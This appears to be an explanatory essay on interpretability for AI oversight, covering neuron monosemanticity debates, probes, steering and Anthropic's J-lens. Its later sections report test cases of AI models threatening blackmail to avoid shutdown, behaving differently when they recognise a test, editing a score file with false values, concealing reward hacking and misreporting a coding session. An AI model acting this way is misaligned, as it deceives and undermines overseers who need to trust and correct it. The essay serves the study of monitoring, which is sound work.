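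If he is right, an overseer gains a lot. All inspectors of a model would study the same neurons, whereas two dictionaries trained on that model can have different entries. Reading neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the model itself rather than an approximation of it. The overseer would still have to deal with attention separately.

### The cat and car neuron

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an article about InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One neuron in the network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading, that cats and cars share no relevant feature and the neuron "just happened" to respond to both.

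Cammarata had seen the images that activate this neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activity. The news site Head Topics, in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The clarification matters because if a cat activates the neuron more than an equally pointed flame does, "V shape" is only part of the description.

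There may be many neurons like this one. Cammarata, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, reports more than a hundred "pose neurons" in InceptionV1. Each detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share, and as far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before. People had been describing neurons by listing the objects in the pictures, which works badly for a neuron that responds to how an object is positioned. When Cammarata gets stuck, he asks himself how he would describe the neuron without using groups of nouns.

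*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. This is a better argument than the V shape because it concerns how the network uses its neurons, not what a person can see in pictures.

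He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, which seemed to be because it had too few neurons for its concepts. In the retrained network, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In small versions, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific cars. He expects the same of language models, with bigger ones having narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

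If that holds, a shortage of neurons makes a network's concepts coarser without forcing unrelated things together. The result is impressive, but it is about a network that Cammarata improved. The original InceptionV1 remains messy in its deep layers, and some evidence contradicts his reading of it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were missing among the neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Cammarata could reply that any broad concept can be cut into narrower ones, but this wouldn't explain why some of the curve detectors had no neuron of their own.

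### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic, since it responds both to a pair of letters and to a phrase about home repairs that doesn't contain them. Cammarata and his co-authors first suggested the idea in a 2021 paper on image models, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

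Under superposition, a network packs unrelated things into one neuron because they rarely occur together. It could do this in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of the neuron's meanings would reveal nothing about the others. Recursive generalization instead predicts that the other meanings are closely related to the main one, so an inspector would know roughly where to look for them.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the observer lacks information. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained words with "pr". The Base64 link is fairly simple, because "pro" can become "cHJv", and any lower-case word starting with "pr"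 in the same position begins with "cHJ". Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to respond to unrelated things because the labelling tool considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

These examples are persuasive, but with enough effort people can find a link between almost any two things, and a chain of small steps can end far from where it started. The link between "iy" and "do it yourself" makes sense in hindsight, but few people who knew that a neuron began with "iy" would have predicted it. This is a problem for an overseer, who needs to know which offshoots a neuron actually has.

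### What the percentages count

Cammarata's headline comparison is between 1.7% of neurons in 2023 and roughly 90% in 2026. The lower figure comes from a project he started at OpenAI to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a language model guessed the neuron's activations from it, much as researchers later did with dictionary entries. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ the guess and $\bar a$ the average activation, the share of variance explained is

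$$1-\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}$$

A perfect set of guesses scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. If one accepts his judgements, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The other 30% would come to around 92,000 neurons in the whole model.

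The 90% is for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, and it counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors:

$$n=\mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x\cdot w_{\text{up}})$$

SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged, so the left-hand factor works as a gate. The right-hand factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive on some text and strongly negative on other text. The block adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, so the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. A pole is one sign of one neuron's activation. GPT-2's neurons use a simpler function that never falls far below zero, so in practice they have one pole each.

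In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. According to the essay, which leaves the details to a technical paper, results were similar in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

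Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and count different things. The 90% figure counts poles, so a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90% of poles would correspond to 81% of neurons with a single main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be different.

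The standard also changed. In 2023 an explanation had to predict activations numerically, but in 2026 a pole only has to have one main job. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 10 tokens out of 100 and inactive on the rest. Five of the ten contain "iy", and the other five belong to "do it yourself". A simulator given only the label "iy" would predict the first five activations and miss the other five, which explains 44% of the variance. The neuron would fail the 2023 test, but Cammarata could count it as having one main job with an offshoot. Even the difference between 1.7% and 70% on GPT-2 XL therefore reflects both better labelling tools and an easier standard, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

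Cammarata acknowledges much of this. In a footnote, he says the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as "one thing". He included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

### Objections and answers

Some people at OpenAI called the essay historic, but many interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata argues in the essay that the exact number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar.

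This definition seems reasonable for someone who wants to understand how a network learns, but it matters more to an overseer. An inspector who labels a neuron by its main job could miss something dangerous that the model does through an offshoot of that job, even though the two are related.

Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture from readings of individual neurons, as his example of pointed objects and socks illustrates. Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, similarly objects that neurons have to be explained in combination. Cammarata, who is more optimistic than most, thinks that each neuron someone understands limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. "Deception", for instance, may turn out to consist of many smaller mechanisms that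 nobody would find by looking for deception. He calls the most ambitious version of this idea highly speculative.

Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, objected that the essay included no rigorous evaluation. The criticism is fair, and Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata had met a higher standard in *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article from the original InceptionV1 project. It classified images at different activation strengths and found that the neurons' weak responses, to images such as edges and angles, were a natural extension of detecting curves, and that any other function would have to be rare. The 2026 essay makes a much broader claim with much less evidence for each neuron.

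In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball welcomes the essay but allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

### The technical paper

The promised paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as one of its five authors. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its feed-forward neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The abstract gives results only for this model, not for Kimi K3.

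The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's view, because weak activations are the hardest to describe and the model can mostly do without them. But the average loss can hide rare effects, as it can for autoencoder reconstructions.

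Tigges and colleagues then looked at what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped the contexts in which a neuron plays the same role into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. "Most" is a weaker claim than 90%, and they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron mainly about Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

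The tests of the descriptions go some way towards answering Potts. Research agents, meaning language models that run their own experiments, wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions were any use:

- A judge model with only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- A simulator with only the description predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
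- Using the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A judge who had only the label "American places" would do well on the Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention an American place. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on the strength of the activations and their effect in the model. It still leaves more than a quarter of the damage unexplained, and it covers only the activations that are easiest to describe.

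In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), examined how few neurons the model needs. The group points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The group then tested 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many per token, roughly 286,000. So even if larger models have narrower neurons, an inspector has far more of them to read for any one prediction. Despite its title, this work doesn't test whether the neurons are readable. The group says it will test the 90% claim next.

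### Reading neurons in combination

A neuron can respond to unrelated things and still have only one effect, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what neurons add instead of what activates them, using the J-lens, a method for reading which words an activation makes a model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text is about either a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

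In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's conclusion in a different way, and it comes from researchers in a programme run by Anthropic, which had done much to popularise sparse autoencoders. They also found support for Hilton's objection, because they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread across many neurons.

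This is encouraging for facts, where an inspector knows what to look for. It is less clear that someone could tell from a long list of sensible labels that the combination is dangerous. Other work suggests that neurons are at least good units for tracing combinations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The study's circuit of ordinary neurons was about as small and as faithful to the model as one made of autoencoder features.

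Many learned features may duplicate single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies transcoder features that read from and write to the same directions as a single neuron and follow its activity. The remaining features vary with the random seed and match the feed-forward block's computation poorly, but they also capture many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. An overseer who read only neurons would avoid much of the arbitrariness of dictionaries but miss some concepts that dictionaries can find.

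For some purposes, researchers can test directly whether neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without using any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result given that the neurons are already part of the model, but it doesn't suggest that they will replace probes for dangers people have already identified.

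### Tests that would settle it

Much of the argument about whether a neuron has "one meaning" is about what that phrase means, and better experiments could avoid it. Researchers could pick neurons at random, fix their descriptions in advance, and have another person or model predict their activations on new text. The text should include near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron, and the predictions should cover weak activations as well as strong ones. The same describer should also explain random directions in activation space. If it does almost as well on those, its explanations of neurons don't mean much.

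For the cat and car neuron, this would mean showing the network pointed and rounded cars, pointed and rounded cats, and pointed objects that are neither. A pointed flame should activate the neuron as much as an equally pointed cat if only the V shape matters, and less if the neuron also responds to something about cats and cars other than their shape.

One could separately test a prediction of recursive generalization by giving a judge a neuron's main meaning and two possible minor meanings, one real and one taken from another neuron. The judge should usually pick the real one if minor meanings develop from the main one, but should do no better than chance if networks pack unrelated meanings together. Minor meanings that did develop from the main one, but that judges consistently fail to pick, would be the ones an overseer is most likely to miss.

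Removing neurons one at a time can't answer Hilton's objection, because other parts may compensate and small errors may add up. A harder test is to replace the activations of all the neurons in a layer with those predicted from their descriptions, and then do the same for several layers. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they replaced most of their modular addition network's neurons with a formula. A comparable result in a language model, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary text, would be very strong evidence that people had understood its neurons together, not just individually.

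## Reading and changing the internal states of released models

For an overseer with one specific worry, such as whether a model is lying, it may be enough to find a direction in the model's activations that correlates with lying and monitor it, without first understanding all of the model's neurons. Researchers can do this with little compute, even on large models already in public use, but they have to know what to look for. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that loosens this requirement by checking for every word in the model's vocabulary.

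### Probes and concept vectors

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects some text with a property and some without it, runs both through the model, and saves the activation vector $x$ from a chosen layer. The probe consists of a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. It estimates the probability that the property is present as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the labels, and leaves the model itself alone.

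The probe computes a single number, $w\cdot x$, from the activation. In a space of 8,000 dimensions, the activation can change along 7,999 independent directions perpendicular to $w$ without affecting that number, so a deception probe will give the same reading whatever the model represents along them. If the dishonest training examples are mostly about money, the probe will probably react to money too.

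Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of such a direction to its activations, which changes what the model does. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, places and kinds of expert. For each concept, they fitted a predictor to the model's activations and took the direction to which its predictions were most sensitive. Adding the vectors steered the models' answers, and the researchers could combine several concepts or carry one over to another language. Steering could also make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Detectors built on the models' internal states identified hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than language models that judged the text directly.

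This is good evidence that looking inside a model can work better than reading its output, at least for problems that people can label. But the researchers chose their list of 512 concepts before they looked, so they would not have noticed a concept that wasn't on it.

### How the J-lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model could put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which activations make the model more likely to output it, immediately or later.

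Suppose someone nudges the stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, by a small amount $\delta$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final layer's vector at that position and at later ones. At position $t'$, the shift is approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly.

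The Jacobian is different for every prompt, because what the later layers do with an activation depends on the context. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, a rescaling and the output matrix $W_U$, which gives every token a score:

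$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, which is the direction in layer $\ell$'s activations that makes the model more likely to say that token.

The averaging separates what a representation is about from how the model uses it in a particular context. Suppose that, across a hundred contexts, a direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 in one context and the score of "spider" by 1 in thirty contexts. The average increases are 0.03 and 0.3, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

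The logit lens, an older method, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. The tuned lens, another older method, is trained to predict the model's eventual output from each layer, and tends to show the answer instead of the steps towards it. On six sets of prompts with a known but unspoken step, the J-lens found the step more reliably than either method, even when the researchers averaged over only ten passages.

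There are more tokens than dimensions, so one can build any activation out of J-lens vectors in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers, after about 25 vectors, adding another typically improves the reconstruction less than adding a random direction would. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

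Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the J-space emerged in training without anyone at the company designing it. The base model already had a J-space before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, which changed the J-space's contents. In one test, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While processing this sentence, the finished model had "unsafe" and "dangerous" near the top of its readout, whereas the base model had "pain" and "now".

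Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. People had been using it for about nine months when Anthropic described a structure that carries much of the model's unspoken reasoning.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Claude correctly answered "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude was using this representation, the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant".

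J-lens vectors overlap, so they first had to work out how much of each was present. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation in this plane is (3.3, 0.4). Its dot product with "ant" is 2.3, which looks like a lot of "ant", but most of that comes from the overlap. The activation contains 3 units of "spider" and only half a unit of "ant":

$$(3.3,\ 0.4) = 3\,(1,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

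Exchanging the two amounts gives half a unit of "spider" and 3 units of "ant", or (2.3, 2.4). In general, if the columns of $V$ are the two vectors, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, $c=V^{+}h$ contains the two amounts and $\sigma$ exchanges them, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Everything outside the plane stays the same. When the researchers did this at every position in the prompt, Claude's answer changed to "6".

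They repeated the test on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model worked out the animal and then used it to find the number. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

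The same swap can change several different calculations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for numbers. Swaps failed most often when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words. Failed swaps don't show which explanation is right.

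In another test, Gurnee and colleagues calculated an ordinary probe direction for each unspoken step from the average activations on prompts that implied that step, then split the direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. For these questions, most of what a probe would detect had little direct effect on the answer.

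### What Claude can do without its J-space

The researchers next suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each of them. They left the components for the model's ten most likely next tokens in place, since removing those might make Claude fail simply because it couldn't say the answer.

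Under the heaviest suppression, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It also did much worse at decoding simple ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on all of these. But it still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and finding answers in a passage.

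On mathematical word problems, Claude did much better under suppression when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate steps means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. This is encouraging for anyone who monitors a model's chain of thought, because it means that some of the reasoning in long calculations moves into text that people can read.

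Two narrower experiments show that Claude can use the same fact in different ways. In the first, the researchers gave it Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. In the second, Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing any counts there didn't affect where Claude ended the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65.

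Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as "automatic" and the others as "flexible". The distinction fits many of the results but is hard to apply in advance. For example, multiple-choice exams and trivia questions both require factual knowledge, but only the trivia scores fell sharply. The researchers say that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the pattern true by definition. They also say they can't predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space. An overseer therefore can't know beforehand whether the reasoning behind a particular danger would show up in the lens.

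The tests were based on global workspace theory, which says that separate specialised systems do most of the brain's processing. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that many of those systems can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space makes information available to many processes in a similar way. The model's weights support this, since feed-forward blocks in the middle layers respond up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

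Some of the differences that Dehaene and Naccache point out also matter to an inspector. They expect a brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons, but the J-space is a set of patterns in units that also carry everything else, so one can't monitor it by watching a few neurons. They also suspect its capacity is smaller than 25 active vectors would suggest, because many of the vectors describe aspects of the same thing. When Claude processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were in the J-space at once, with one or two in any single layer.

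Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether concepts enter the workspace abruptly, as the theory predicts. In response, the researchers added an experiment that blended the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, activations changed roughly in proportion to the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they mostly settled on one country or the other. An inspector who reads a single country in the later layers may therefore see no sign that the input was ambiguous.

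The commentary's most important warning is that reports may not match what happened. People often give sincere but wrong explanations of their own decisions, and Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar weakness. They cite the earlier Claude model that described carrying the 1 in addition, although its attribution graph showed a different method. If they are right, the J-space could contain an account of a decision that the model would readily give but that had little to do with how the model made it.

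### Unspoken signs of being tested

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude acts as a company's email assistant. It comes across emails showing that an executive is having an affair and will shut Claude down that day. Some earlier Claude models threatened to reveal the affair, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests the model had represented the situation as staged. Gurnee and colleagues selected 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed their directions from the middle layers.

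With these directions removed, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none in 180. In most of the altered runs, it still refused and gave ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only part of why it had behaved well. That part still matters to anyone who relies on such tests, because treating the 180 unaltered runs as a random sample of real use would give 95% confidence that the blackmail rate was below about 1.7%, well under the 7% seen with the directions removed.

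The experiment compared the altered and unaltered models, so it doesn't rule out a more general effect of removing 28 directions. Removing 28 unrelated directions with a similar effect on the activations would help check this. The direction of the result is still plausible, and the J-lens also picks up signs of testing elsewhere. The researchers compared 16 evaluations with real conversations and coding sessions, using a simple score based on two words, "fictional" and "simulation". Twelve evaluations scored higher than the coding sessions, and ten scored higher than the conversations. Rewriting prompts from 11 sets of tests to look more like real use lowered the score on every set, but the drop was statistically significant on only eight.

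The lens also revealed assessments that Claude left out of its replies. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic, it answered as if the results didn't exist, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Before the release of Opus 4.6, testers asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

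A model can represent "manipulation" because it is carrying out a plan to deceive or because the word accurately describes the text it is producing, and the word alone isn't enough to tell which. The blackmail experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the representation and the behaviour changed too.

### Signs of intent in models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks and, as a result, had begun to misbehave in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared near the top of the lens's output at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. These words were common for the misbehaving model, even when the request offered no opportunity to cheat, and almost absent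 for a comparison model.

These signs appeared before the model learned to cheat, which complicates the result. Its training began with documents that described ways to cheat, and the words were already common after this stage. It then practised on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. The words became more common with practice and less common after safety training, so the signal does seem to follow the behaviour to some extent. But the lens may partly have detected an association between coding and cheating rather than an intention to cheat. The signal was also strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and weaker over the first 20 tokens that the model chose for itself.

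The other model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. One supposed flaw was that they favoured recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes and concealed the reason. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model on any prompt, and the logit lens did not find either word in the misbehaving model.

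This is an impressive result for a method that needs no training on examples of misbehaviour. But the researchers knew about the hidden objective, so they knew which words to count. Someone without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that consisted mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat", and work out what they meant.

### Changing what a model represents

If a model's silent reasoning depends on text it could produce, training it to produce different text might also change that reasoning. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted partly finished tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with a short reflection on its principles. They trained it only on the reflections, not on finishing the tasks.

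They then tested the model without asking for any reflection. In one test, it had to report on a coding session in which an agent had failed to find a bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-space, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference. On a test with roles that required deception, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions for ethical words raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have come from something else.

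This supports the claim that the J-space influences behaviour, and the training may be a good way to make models more honest. It could also complicate monitoring. If training can fill the J-space with reassuring words, an overseer would need to check that those words still affect what the model does, as the researchers did here by removing them.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one vector for each token, but many concepts have no single token. "Blackmail" and "photosynthesis" each take several, so the lens shows at best a fragment such as "black" or "phot". To get around this, the researchers had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and built a vector for each word from the average activations just before it would appear. These vectors worked about equally well for short and long words, but they sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, and someone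 still had to choose the words in advance. Another version, which takes more compute, trains another model to propose whole phrases. At the sign-off of the email about the affair, it produced "blackmail him by revealing".

Even when the lens finds the right words, it gives them only as an unordered list. In one test, an AI investigator used the lens to judge claims about a model that had been shown a reward function that rewarded even numbers. Asked for an odd number, the model had answered "42". The lens produced "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the investigator couldn't tell from these words whether the model suspected it was being tested. It scored 4.5 out of 10, while an investigator using a method that produces full sentences scored 10. That method had also supplied the answers that counted as correct, so the comparison favoured it. Some of the lens's readouts made no sense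 to the researchers.

J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Claude may not have formed anything it could put into words by that point, or it may represent such things in a form the lens can't read.

The most serious limitation for oversight is that most of what Claude represents lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. After excluding features that simply produce the next word, they found that no more than about 15% of the entries in any layer lined up with the J-space. The rest mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. That is somewhat reassuring, but such dictionaries are also incomplete. The researchers also note that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became as automatic as ending a line at the right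 width. They recommend using the lens alongside other methods and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

### Checks on open models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and outsiders can try it on open models through the website Neuronpedia. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from Dehaene, Naccache and other experts, and includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also shows that the lens can give readable results outside Anthropic's models.

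*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried a version of the spider prompt on Google's Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model with 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then "legs" and "claws" in later layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens can find unspoken steps earlier, but a readable word doesn't show that Gemma uses the concept. The stronger claims about what the J-space does need to be tested with swaps and suppression in other developers' models as well.

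### Concepts without a name

The J-lens works best when a model's concepts match words that people already use. In another experiment, researchers searched AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, for concepts that had no such words. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, not from human games, so it could have developed ideas that no player had described.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, compared the lines of play that AlphaZero selected with worse ones from its search, and looked for directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept directions that seemed unlike anything in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the network using example positions. They then picked chess puzzles that illustrated the concept each direction represented and gave them to four grandmasters. All four tried some of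 the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn a concept from a network without a word for it, if they see enough good examples. The J-lens would probably show such a concept as loosely related words, or as nothing recognisable.

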